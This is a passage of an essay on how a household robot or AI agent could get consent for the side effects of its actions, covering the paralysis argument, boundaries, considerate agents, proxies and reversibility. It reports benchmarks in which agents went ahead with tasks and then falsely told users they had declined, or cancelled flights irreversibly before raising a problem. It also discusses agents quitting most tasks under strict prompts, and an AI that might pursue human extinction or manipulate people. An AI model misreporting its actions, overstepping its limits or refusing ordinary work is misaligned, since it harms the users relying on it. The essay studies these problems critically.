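It may be possible to separate the two uses. One part of the system would decide which effects are material. Another would present them to the owner in a set form and at a set time, without access to predictions of the owner's answer. The wording would still influence the owner, but the robot couldn't adjust it to get a particular answer. Another reader of Kumar's post suggested that an AI should respect people's preferences about how such exchanges should go. An owner could choose the form and time when buying the robot, before it has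 had any chance to influence the choice, though the manufacturer would have had that chance.

A third reader doubted that consent should always come first, because it assumes that each person is the best available judge of their own well-being. That is usually true among adults, but it might not be true beside a superintelligence that cared about the person. This reader would want such a system to keep them away from dangers too complex for them to understand, as a babysitter distracts a baby, and to offer a choice wherever they could make an informed one. An owner can plainly understand a scratched floor, so the system would still ask about that. For more complex dangers, the argument depends on the system caring about the person, and someone who can't understand the danger would have trouble checking whether it does. Someone who wants this protection could still ask for it in advance, while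 the system is weak enough for them to refuse.

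## Deciding whose consent is needed

The customer gets to the shop after the robot and finds no bananas. The robot foresaw a 0.3 probability of this, and it plainly matters to the customer, who came for bananas, but nobody asked for the customer's consent. The owner's consent isn't enough, because an owner can waive only their own claims.

Demski's post raises this problem and leaves it open. His robot has one designated user, but he thinks an approach to alignment must eventually deal with everybody, and getting everybody's consent seems impossible. He suggests requiring consent only from the people an action affects. A low-impact errand would need the consent of those involved, while an action that affected the whole future would need everyone's, though he put a question mark after that last part.

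Requiring consent from everyone an action affects is too demanding, even for a robot's small errand, if "affects" has its ordinary meaning. The errand affects far more than 1,000 people, including the next customer, the driver who waits while the robot crosses the street, and anyone who has to step round it in the shop. Each of them could veto it. If each person independently agreed with a probability of 0.99, a group of 100 would agree unanimously 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 tries.

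### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) traces what happens when someone drives to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other drivers. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, delays other people, and has children who do the same. The average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so roughly one in a hundred of the drivers born because of the trip will be in a fatal accident. The trip also prevents the births of other drivers who would have had fatal accidents. Anyone who follows this reasoning can foresee that there will be some such deaths, but not any particular one.

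The argument adds several moral premises, most of which people who believe in strict limits on harming others tend to accept:

- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing the same harm.
- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. A driver hurrying to save five people from the tide may not run over one person on the path.
- Providing a benefit yourself is no better than allowing it. If you could save one person with the only vial of a drug, or let someone else save five with it, you should let the five live.
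- When the outcome is uncertain, an agent should choose the action with the best expected result, counting harms it does more heavily than harms it allows.
- An ordinary action's distant effects matter far more than its immediate ones, and nobody has reason to expect more good than harm among them.
- Someone who stays still mostly allows what follows, and doesn't do it.

Suppose the robot's errand to get bananas will eventually cause 100 deaths and save 100 other people. If the robot stays in, the first group will live and the second will die. Score a death as −2 if the robot causes it and −1 if the robot allows it, and a life saved as 1 either way. Going scores 100 × (−2) + 100 = −100, and staying scores −100 + 100 = 0. The robot should therefore stay in unless the bananas are worth as much as saving 100 lives, and the same reasoning forbids nearly everything else it could do.

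MacAskill and Mogensen think it absurd to conclude that people should sit still until they starve, though they mention that the ideal death in Jain ethics takes this form. Their preferred way to avoid this conclusion is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, where the possible benefits may be large enough to justify the harms. That justification doesn't satisfy a consent rule, because benefiting some people greatly doesn't mean that others have consented.

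A strict consent rule also leads to paralysis more quickly, because someone whom the errand will harm in 2150 doesn't exist yet and can't agree to anything. Demski's robot is always allowed to stay in, because its owner put it there, so following the strict rule would only make it of little use to its owner. But staying still isn't always acceptable. In one of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. Similarly, a robot that has stopped on a visitor's foot should move off it, whatever its owner has agreed to.

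### Replies based on foresight and risk

One reply, from the philosopher James Lenman, is that effects no conscientious person could foresee don't bear on whether an action is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what makes an effect unforeseeable. If an effect is unforeseeable whenever its probability is below a fixed threshold, you could ignore a risk just below that threshold whether it threatened one person or a million. A consent rule based on materiality avoids this mistake because it depends on severity as well as probability. But it must then count the distant deaths, because they are severe and, taken together, almost certain.

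Others point out that the deaths result from other drivers' choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who knows that a dictator will use his weapons to murder civilians. The trader does wrong by selling them, even though the dictator does the killing and could buy elsewhere. This case differs from the banana errand, though, because the trader knows what the weapons are for. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* offers a narrower idea of causing. On this view, your parents' marriage caused your birth because it made a child with their genes more likely. A schoolteacher who once taught your mother didn't cause your birth, even though the teaching was also part of the chain of events that led to it.

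The most useful reply for a consent rule is also based on what an action makes more likely. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) defends the view that if an action doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The robot's trip is as likely to save any given person from a distant car crash as to cause one. On Unruh's view, each of the 100 deaths therefore scores −1 whether the robot goes or stays. Both options score 0, so the choice depends on the bananas. This view implies that the robot needn't ask for consent from people whose prospects it leaves unchanged, so it needn't ask about the hurricanes either.

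MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a version of this reply and rejected it because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from stopping for a pedestrian when stopping would cause a greater number of patients inside to die. Every resident is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's prospects. They still think it would be wrong for the town to use it, and they note that no morally responsible agent decides to hit the pedestrian.

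The case is easier for an AI that needs consent. The rule applies to the on-board AI itself when it detects someone in the road. Driving on raises that person's risk of death from almost zero to near certainty, so the AI needs their consent. The residents may have consented years earlier, if they understood the brakes and were free to refuse, but their improved prospects don't show that they did. The banana robot should likewise use its latest forecast to compare prospects before each action, not only when its owner buys it.

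Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, reports that some of them judge actions by people's prospects and others by outcomes, and that both approaches have problems. Judging by prospects gives moral importance to seemingly irrelevant information about who people are. A robot would need consent to harm one customer it could identify, but perhaps not to impose the same harm on an unidentified customer among a thousand, because each customer's risk would barely change. It would also need to ask for consent less often if it avoided finding out who would suffer, so this test must be combined with the duty to search for effects.

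### Consent from people who do not exist yet

Comparing someone's prospects with and without an action is hard when the person will exist only if the robot acts. Suppose the owner asks the robot to book an appointment at a fertility clinic. Any child born as a result will suffer serious pain at some point, and the robot can't ask for the child's consent first.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that reasoning of this kind could make an AI dangerous. Deontology is the family of moral theories built on duties and permissions that don't depend mainly on good results. It looks like a safe thing to give an AI because many versions forbid harming people. One version, based on consent, leads to anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong:

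1. It is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without their consent.
2. Having a child imposes serious harms on the child.
3. The child cannot consent beforehand.
4. People who never exist have no rights, so remaining childless wrongs nobody.
5. Having children is therefore wrong.

Another version of the argument has no premise about consent. Its premises are that a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms, and that the good in a typical life isn't dramatically greater than the bad. It doesn't depend on the anti-natalist David Benatar's assumption that most lives are very bad.

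The clinic robot would probably refuse to make the call. D'Alessandro explains that a more capable AI might go further, because it might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, which would involve it in creating enormous numbers of beings who can suffer. If its aim is to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it might kill or disable the 10 billion or so people alive now to avoid helping to create 10²³ others. If it must also avoid wrongdoing along the way, it might decide that painless sterilisation is permissible, or persuade a small group of leaders that humanity should die out. People usually start to doubt their moral theory when they discover it implies that humanity should go extinct, but D'Alessandro thinks we can't rely on an AI to do the same.

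The robot would kill people only if it treated consent as something to maximise over time. Demski's rule instead limits what the robot may do now. Killing or sterilising 10 billion people without their consent breaks that rule, however many later violations it would prevent. This seems a strong reason to build consent in as a limit on each action rather than as a goal.

Persuasion is harder to rule out. A consent-based robot wouldn't try to persuade people to accept human extinction unless its owner asked it to, but an anti-natalist owner might. Agreement obtained through manipulation would be worthless, yet D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and honest argument when the speaker is superhumanly skilful. He argues that extinction brought about by persuasion would still be a tragedy, much as a suicide under heavy social pressure is, even if everyone had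 in some sense chosen it.

D'Alessandro also considers ways to make the duties safer. Designers could add safety rules that override everything else, but an AI that could satisfy its duty not to harm only by promoting anti-natalism would have contradictory instructions. Designers could instead count a harm as only twice as important as an equal benefit, which would permit having children whose lives contained at least twice as much good as bad. But the closer the two weights are, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's answer to the paralysis argument, but that answer doesn't clearly cover a child who has no prospects before conception.

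A simpler change to the consent rule is to require consent only from people who exist when the robot acts. The parents' agreement is then enough for the clinic appointment. But the robot could also help someone conceive a child who was certain to live in agony, because the child's consent would not be required. The child's welfare therefore has to count for something, even though the child has no veto.

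### Boundaries

Most people would think it odd to ask the next customer's permission, even though that customer exists and the errand makes their prospects worse. Andrew Critch's posts on boundaries, which began in July 2022, help explain why. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or in something like cyberspace. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. He distinguishes these from arbitrary social norms.

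Critch introduced boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory. The standard solutions depend on what each side will get if the talks fail, but they don't explain where those fallbacks come from. A person can often go home and do their own thing, and that fallback is secure only because other people leave the home alone. Consent relies on similar protection, since a refusal means little if the person who refuses loses what they had anyway.

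When the robot buys the shop's last bunch of bananas, the customer can still go home with everything they brought. The robot has not touched the customer's body, purse or house, and the shop, which owned the bananas, agreed to sell them. A rule that requires consent only for crossing a boundary therefore lets the robot buy the last bunch without asking the customer, but not take a bunch out of the customer's bag.

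*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* includes a more ambitious proposal for using the idea: keep superintelligent capabilities in a box and extract only plans for limited tasks over a limited time, after verifying that the plans don't violate people's natural boundaries. The AI wouldn't have to care about people for their own sake.

If every boundary crossing needed consent, the robot would have to stay at home, because a neighbour hears its wheels and it leaves a little dust on the shop floor. Someone must therefore decide which crossings are material. Boundaries also fail to protect people who depend on something outside their own boundaries. If the robot bought all the food in a town cut off by floods, it would not have entered the other residents' homes, but going home would no longer be a tolerable fallback for them. D'Alessandro mentions the same weakness in libertarian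 theories, which centre on self-ownership, when one person acquires all of a scarce vital resource.

### Weighing interests without asking

The method in *Be Considerate* would make the robot take the next customer into account without asking them anything. In its basic form, when the robot finishes its task in state s′, its reward for that last step is

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

where r₁ is its ordinary reward and γ discounts the future. Each V is a possible value function, which gives how well somebody else can expect to do from that state, and P(V) is its probability. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, determine how much the robot's own reward and other people's prospects count.

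One experiment simulated a workshop with a single key, which two agents each needed to make a box. The agents worked at the same time, and the considerate agent received a share of the other's reward as it went along. With α₁ set to 1, the results depended on α₂ as follows.

| Weight on the other agent | Considerate agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
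| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the considerate agent gave the other agent's points a weight below 1/90, it left with the key. Returning the key would have meant losing 1 point while the other agent gained 90, so it returned the key only above that weight. At weights above 1, it also waited for the other agent to use the key first, giving up 8 points so that the other agent gained 8.

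*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a robot chef in a shared student kitchen. The chef shouldn't finish the milk if other people may need some later. The banana robot could reason similarly. Suppose a full bunch is worth 10 points to the owner and half a bunch is worth 8, and the next customer loses 10 points if there are no bananas left. Buying the full bunch scores 10 − α₂ × 0.3 × 10, and buying half scores 8, so the robot leaves half the bunch if α₂ is above about 0.67. It would also leave food for the other residents during the flood, which the boundary rule didn't require.

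A worst-case version of the formula replaces the average with the lowest value that has nonzero probability. If some possible customer would be desperate without bananas, this version could stop the robot from ever buying the last bunch. Another version penalises losses to other people but gives no credit for gains.

Weighing works badly when the robot could use something that belongs to someone else. In another of the simulations, a short path crosses Alice's garden. The agent loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her no weight tramples them, and one with a weight of 1 goes round. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person, Bob, to take the long way too. Nobody asks Alice whether she wants a fence. Even the agent with a weight of 1 would presumably cross her garden if the detour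 were more than 20 steps, although the garden is hers and she could have said no.

*Be Considerate* also acknowledges that different people's rewards may be on different scales and that it doesn't show how to obtain realistic value functions. A robot that had to guess how much strangers wanted bananas could easily get it wrong. If the robot doesn't cross a stranger's boundaries, a rough guess still seems better than ignoring that person's interests, and much more practical than asking every stranger.

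### Rules that people make together

Neither approach deals well with many robots at once. Suppose 60 owners each send a robot to buy bananas at a shop that has 40 bunches. The shelf will be empty by noon, but it would also be empty if any one robot stayed at home. Each robot can truthfully predict that its own trip makes no difference to the afternoon customers. No robot crosses those customers' boundaries, and a robot that weighs only its own effect on them will count that effect as zero.

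People can make one collective decision about all 60 trips. The shop could reserve 15 bunches for the afternoon, or the residents could vote on how much robots may buy. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a group use a voting method to combine its members' values into one value function for the robot to consider. Ramana Kumar also moved towards joint decisions because he worried about powerful agents steering other people's wishes.

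A customer who voted against the winning rule hasn't consented to it, but had a say in it and can try to change it. That is more than the customer gets from the robot's private calculation, and nobody can veto everyone else's shopping. The vote excludes visitors from the next town, children, and people not yet born. A majority could also vote to let robots roll across Alice's garden, so things that a person alone controls should not be put to a vote.

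I expect most errands to need all of this to some degree, but the next customer's case is fairly clear. The robot doesn't need that customer's permission, but it should obey any limit the shop or town has set and, within that limit, consider leaving some bananas behind.

### Those who cannot consent

Demski notes that people often help animals and children against their will. An owner takes a protesting cat to the vet, and a parent changes a baby's nappy. A robot that always needed the consent of whoever it touched could do neither. Demski suggests that other principles may apply to those who cannot give informed consent.

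For a baby, the robot can get permission from a parent acting as a *proxy*, someone who decides on another's behalf. A proxy's permission has to be narrower than that of an owner, who may have a floor scratched for no reason. A parent may not, for example, tell the robot to leave the baby in a wet nappy all day.

The usual guide for a proxy is *hypothetical consent*, meaning what the person would agree to if they could understand the choice. This works well for the nappy, since hardly anyone would refuse to be clean and dry. It also offers an answer to the consent-based argument for anti-natalism, because most people are glad to be alive and would presumably have agreed to be born, while a child certain to live in agony would not. Hypothetical consent is close to meaningless for the cat, because an animal that could understand veterinary medicine would be too unlike a cat. It seems more honest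 to say that the robot acts for the cat's welfare. *Be Considerate* extends consideration to things that can't hold opinions, such as waterways and the climate, and animals fit easily into the same scheme.

Hypothetical consent becomes dangerous when the person can decide for themselves. The confused golem insists that it loves life, but it would agree to die if it saw its situation clearly, so a robot relying on hypothetical consent would kill it. This is the charge of *paternalism*, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Hypothetical consent should therefore never override a refusal by someone capable of making the decision. Whether someone is capable also depends on the decision, since a four-year-old can refuse a banana but can't sensibly refuse a vaccination.

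### Adults and effects beyond their understanding

Demski's suggestion raises an awkward question, because adults also can't understand some consequences of what a very capable AI might do. He asks whether the robot should act on people's preferences in those matters without needing their consent.

Not understanding how an AI's plan works usually shouldn't exclude people from deciding whether to accept it, because they can still understand the result. Jerry Canterbury could have understood a 1% risk of paralysis without following his surgeon's technique. Suppose a household robot proposes to enter its owner's home battery in a scheme that trades electricity among a million houses. The owner can't check the mathematics, but they can still decide whether 200 dollars a year is worth one extra blackout every ten years.

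A harder case would be an offer to alter the owner's brain so that they enjoyed things no human has ever enjoyed. Possibly no honest summary could tell the owner enough to judge the offer, and if they said yes, they might know little more than the name of what they had agreed to. If nothing terrible will happen without the change, the robot should leave the owner as they are. If doing nothing is also dangerous, the owner could rely on a proxy they chose earlier, such as a group of specialists with no stake in the answer.

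Richard Ngo's *Moral Strategies at Different Capability Levels* gives a useful vocabulary for these cases. It divides altruism towards another agent into three kinds:

- *Care* is concern for the other's welfare, as the person who cares defines it.
- *Cooperation* is concern for the other's ability to achieve their own goals, as they define them.
- *Deference* is concern for obeying the other.

Ngo thinks care is mainly suited to dealing with agents who are much less capable than oneself or unable to decide for themselves, such as animals and infants. Cooperation suits dealing with agents of similar ability, and deference suits dealing with trustworthy agents who are much more capable. When a reader quoted this under Kumar's post on consent, the person who replied called the division useful but was very wary of recommending care for the less capable, because of paternalism.

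The worry is serious for AI. If capability alone decided whose consent is needed, a system far more capable than any human would owe people care, by its own definition of their welfare, and could treat every adult as people treat infants. But Ngo's description also mentions those who can't decide for themselves, and it works better to ask, for each decision, whether the person can make it. An owner who can't follow the battery scheme's mathematics can still decide about the floor, however clever the robot is. The robot has reason to defer about the floor because the floor belongs to the owner and the robot might be wrong about what the owner wants, not because the owner is more capable.

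Someone other than the robot should decide whether an adult lacks the capacity to consent. If the robot could classify its owner as unable to understand a scratch it will cause, it would no longer have to mention the scratch, and training that rewards finished errands would favour that classification. The robot should initially assume that any adult can decide. If it has doubts, it can explain the effect again in plainer words, and if that fails, it can call the relative or doctor the owner named when buying the robot.

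## Preparing for effects nobody foresaw

Suppose the owner covers the hall floor with a rug and sends the robot out for bananas. As it rolls past the bookcase, a vase falls from the top shelf and breaks. The robot had run its simulations and inspected its wheels but found no sign that the vase might fall, and the owner hadn't thought of it either.

The robot couldn't have asked for consent to breaking the vase, because it would first have had to predict that the vase might fall, and the breakage would then have been foreseen. It could have asked the owner to accept "anything else that may happen", but that would include a house fire, and few people who would accept a broken vase would also accept a fire.

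### Agreeing to surprises in general

An owner can still agree in advance to how often surprises may happen, how bad they may get and what the robot must do about them.

The robot's maker can count surprises even if it can't predict them. If robots of the same model have run 100,000 errands and caused unpredicted damage on 50, the owner can decide whether a rate of one errand in 2,000 is acceptable. A single household's record is much weaker evidence. After 300 errands without a surprise, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Neither count includes disasters so rare that they haven't happened yet.

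The robot can't promise that unpredicted damage will stay below 50 dollars, because it would have to predict the damage to know that. But it can operate under limits that hold whatever goes wrong. A robot carrying 5 dollars can't lose more than 5 dollars of the owner's cash, and a light, slow robot won't knock down a wall. Impact penalties also help by discouraging large changes that nobody thought to list. The maker can also agree to pay for damage above a fixed amount, which limits the owner's loss however large the damage is.

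The robot can also agree to stop and tell the owner when something unexpected happens. None of these terms should cover effects that the required search would have revealed. Otherwise, a robot could get permission for more effects by searching less.

### What researchers tell volunteers

Researchers testing a new drug can't list all its risks, because finding them is part of the trial's purpose. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires them to tell participants about any reasonably foreseeable risks. Where appropriate, they must also say that the procedure may carry risks that are currently unforeseeable, and promise to pass on significant new findings that may affect a participant's willingness to continue.

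The same rule limits what participants accept. They may leave at any time without penalty. The consent form may not make them give up their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence. If the research carries more than minimal risk, the researchers must explain whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries.

A banana robot could adapt this into a short notice: "Something I can't predict may go wrong. If it does, I'll stop and tell you, and you can call me back at any time." Accepting those terms doesn't excuse the maker for a defect such as a badly fitted wheel.

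Stopping also needs planning. Where appropriate, researchers have to explain how a participant can withdraw in an orderly way. A robot that halts whenever something unexpected happens may halt in the middle of the street, so the owner and the robot should agree that it will get to the pavement before stopping.

Review boards can sometimes waive consent altogether. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver. The board, not the researcher, makes this decision. A robot that could grant itself a waiver whenever it judged a risk to be small would be presuming consent again. If someone has already declined to let researchers store and reuse their samples, the federal rule bars a board from waiving consent for that use.

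### Consent or a waiver

Ethicists have argued about open-ended consent mainly for biobanks, which store blood and tissue for later studies. Under *broad consent*, donors agree in general terms to studies that nobody has designed yet. Sheehan (2011), in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?*, reports the objection that such consent can't be fully autonomous, because donors don't know specifically how researchers will use their samples. An interviewee in *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples*, a study in Ghana and Kenya, considered it plainly invalid and asked how anyone could consent to something they didn't know. Ethics committee members in Colombia, interviewed for *A blank check or a global public good?*, worried that researchers would treat it as a blank check and wanted limits on future uses.

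*Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* suggests, however, that regular public information about current research, together with a right to withdraw, may answer much of the objection. It also reports the argument that forbidding broad consent is paternalistic, since nobody has to take part in research and some people find the terms acceptable. In further support of open-ended consent, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that participants' ignorance of a side effect is generally thought compatible with informed consent if they don't know about it only because research into it is at an early stage.

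Critics could reply that this is really a waiver, in which someone gives up the right to be informed. (Manson and O'Neill use the term differently, since for them all consent waives some claim.) The encyclopedia reports that bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving doctors carte blanche. It describes a waiver as easier to accept if the person can take it back, and suggests that some rights, such as the right to leave a trial, may be impossible to waive.

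Whether a robot's owner is consenting to an effect or waiving information about it seems to depend on whether anybody has that information. An owner who says "Spare me the details" when the robot knows a scratch is likely gives up information that exists, which is a waiver. If nobody knows that a vase may fall, the owner gives up nothing by not hearing about it. They knowingly accept a risk they can't identify, which seems close enough to consent, though only to the risk and not to a broken vase. Once the vase breaks, the information exists, and a robot that carried on under the old agreement without mentioning it would be relying on a waiver the owner never gave.

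Open-ended consent also gets weaker with time. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* notes that broad consent can last up to 30 years in Europe, during which laws and research practices may change radically. It distinguishes broad consent, which usually has limits, committee review or a right to withdraw, from *blanket consent*, which has no limits. An owner who accepts the risk of surprises during a one-hour errand accepts much less than one who gives the robot permission to fetch bananas for 30 years.

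### Being able to undo the damage

If an agent saves a copy of a file before editing it, the owner can recover whatever the edit destroys, including things nobody knew were at risk. Reversible steps protect people without anyone having to predict the harm, which is one reason OpenAI's rules tell models to prefer them.

In November 2026 Waghmare and Sufi proposed sorting AI agents' actions into five classes by whether anyone can undo them, and suggested a policy for each class.

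| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget the user has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Closing a browser tab that may hold unsaved work | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without explicit authorisation |

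An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A sent message fails the last condition, because deleting it from the server doesn't remove it from the reader's memory. Making a backup therefore doesn't lower the class of a disclosure.

Undoing one change can also destroy another. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added someone else's later edit, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the other person's work in all 8 cases. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file alone and deferred the decision.

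People may not agree on what counts as reversible. Of 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's draft list, 203 can change something, and they rated 115 of those R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of his other ratings were higher than the draft's. The differences come partly from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it.

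The scheme also has limits when effects are unforeseen, because it classifies an action on the assumption that the action succeeds as requested, and a saved copy of one file doesn't cover other files or any automatic process that the edit sets off. To save the right copies, an agent needs to know what its edit can affect, though not how the edit will cause harm. The robot hadn't thought of the vase as part of its errand, and a photograph taken beforehand wouldn't have let anyone restore it. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to physical state in R3, where the agent has to ask each time. That suits a scratched floor, but if R3 included every physical change, a household robot would have to ask before every movement.

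### Whether agents stop in time

A duty to stop is useful only if agents recognise when it applies. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs by a single detail that makes acting wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask. Five of the eight kinds of detail are visible from the start, such as a missing amount or contradictory instructions. The other three appear only during the work, when a tool fails, two pieces of evidence conflict or a new risk emerges.

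An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. The best of the 17 models scored 59.5%.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should stop | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

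In 2.6% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent went ahead and then told the user it had declined. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous kind of failure because the user gets both the damage and a false assurance. Agents can also take an irreversible step before they notice a problem. Seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

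In tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the agents' failures happened after a tool had returned the warning sign. Those agents had the information and carried on, so a better forecast wouldn't have helped them. The models were also about as likely to refuse or ask when a task would change something (63%) as when it only called for a report (62%).

Newer models may be better at stopping, but getting better at finishing tasks doesn't guarantee it. Across successive versions, Claude models improved at stopping by 13 percentage points and Gemini models by 22, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

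Telling an agent to quit when it can't rule out harm can make it safer. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions and high stakes, such as those involving bank transfers and smart locks. One prompt only mentioned that the model could quit. A stricter prompt required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On a scale from 0 to 3, the stricter prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while the milder prompt raised safety by 0.17.

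The results behind these averages varied widely between models. With the stricter prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o gained 0.97 in safety but lost 0.31 in helpfulness. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly.

The simulator was set up to make agents fail, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, which would explain how a model can abandon most of its tasks and remain as helpful as before. Quitting would reduce helpfulness much more on ordinary errands, which agents usually complete.

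Taken literally, the stricter instruction would also stop the robot from ever leaving home, because it can never rule out that a trip will have negative consequences. The models evidently applied it more loosely, since GPT-5 quit only 12% of the tasks. A robot needs a narrower condition for quitting than the possibility of harm.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes *informed abstention*, in which an agent pauses when it lacks a specific detail, confirmation of a fact or authorisation that its next step requires. The pause blocks that step without ending the task. The agent names what is missing, then asks for it, makes one limited check or hands over to a person, and records what it did. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, enforcing this while the agents ran blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and kept usability at 75–92% in the authorised scenarios.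 A robot that had assumed it could roll down a hall without breaking anything would pause when a vase started to fall, because it could no longer confirm that assumption.

### What to do about a surprise

If a robot stopped and reported every small departure from its forecast, its owner would soon stop paying attention. OHRP's *Reviewing and Reporting Unanticipated Problems Involving Risks to Subjects or Others* (2007), guidance from the US office that oversees the protection of research volunteers, sets three conditions for the surprises researchers must report. The event must be unexpected in its nature, severity or frequency. The research must have caused it, or there must be a reasonable possibility that it did. The event must also suggest a greater risk of harm than anyone had recognised. The broken vase meets all three conditions, and so would a vase that wobbled but stayed on the shelf,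 because the test doesn't require actual harm.

When an effect passes this test, the robot should stop as soon as it safely can, and before any step that could repeat or worsen the damage. It should then tell the owner what happened, what may have caused it and how sure it is of the cause.

An AI system should normally report damage before trying to undo it, because a repair is a new action with its own side effects. Glue might ruin a valuable vase that a restorer could have saved, and restoring a file can erase a colleague's work. Immediate danger is an exception. OHRP recognises that researchers may change a study before the review board approves the change, to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. Similarly, if a baby is crawling towards the broken china, the robot should block the way first and explain afterwards. Otherwise it should undo the damage only if the owner agrees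 or has already agreed to that kind of repair.

From then on, the effect counts as foreseen. OHRP suggests responses such as adding the new risk to consent forms and telling people who have already enrolled. The robot should include falling objects in its model of the errand, and its maker should warn other owners.

The maker is also better able to notice some surprises. OHRP points out that in many studies, researchers must analyse data on all the participants to tell that a known problem is happening too often. If each robot breaks something once every two years, an owner may put it down to bad luck, but a maker with 10,000 robots in use will have about 5,000 breakages a year to explain.

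### The second banana trip

The owner buys another vase for 60 dollars, puts it on the same shelf and asks for more bananas. The robot estimates a 0.5 chance that vibration from its wheels brought down the first vase. If not, the cat probably did. The robot also estimates that, if vibration was the cause, this trip has a 0.4 chance of bringing down the new vase. The chance of the robot breaking it is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the expected damage is 12 dollars, several times the price of the bananas.

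The robot has to mention this even though it may not have broken the vase. OHRP's test requires only a reasonable possibility that the research caused the harm, and waiting for proof might mean breaking several more vases. The robot also shouldn't take the new command as acceptance of the risk. The owner knows that the first vase broke, but putting another in the same place suggests that they blame the cat. If the robot explains that its wheels may have shaken the shelf and that there is about a one in five chance of it happening again, the owner can move the vase.

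The robot also has to decide how broadly to apply what it has learned. If it now foresees only broken vases, it may knock a clock off the same shelf next week and call that unforeseen too. The fine-tuned office agents made a similar mistake when they apparently learned to ask before using tools with certain names. But if the robot treats everything fragile in the house as at risk, it will ask too many questions. A sensible compromise is to consider whatever the suspected cause could affect, which here means anything loose on furniture near the robot's route. With the owner's permission, the robot could also take everything off the bookcase, roll past and see whether the shelf shakes.

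Suppose the owner moves the vase, the robot sets out, and something else that nobody predicted goes wrong. The owner had accepted a risk of one surprise in every 2,000 errands. If that figure were right for this house and the two surprises were unrelated, the chance of having one on both trips would be one in 4 million. The figure is almost certainly too low here, perhaps because the house has old floors or the robot has a fault. The owner agreed to unknown risks based on that figure, so the robot should report that the risk is higher than it had said and stay at home until the owner decides whether to accept it.
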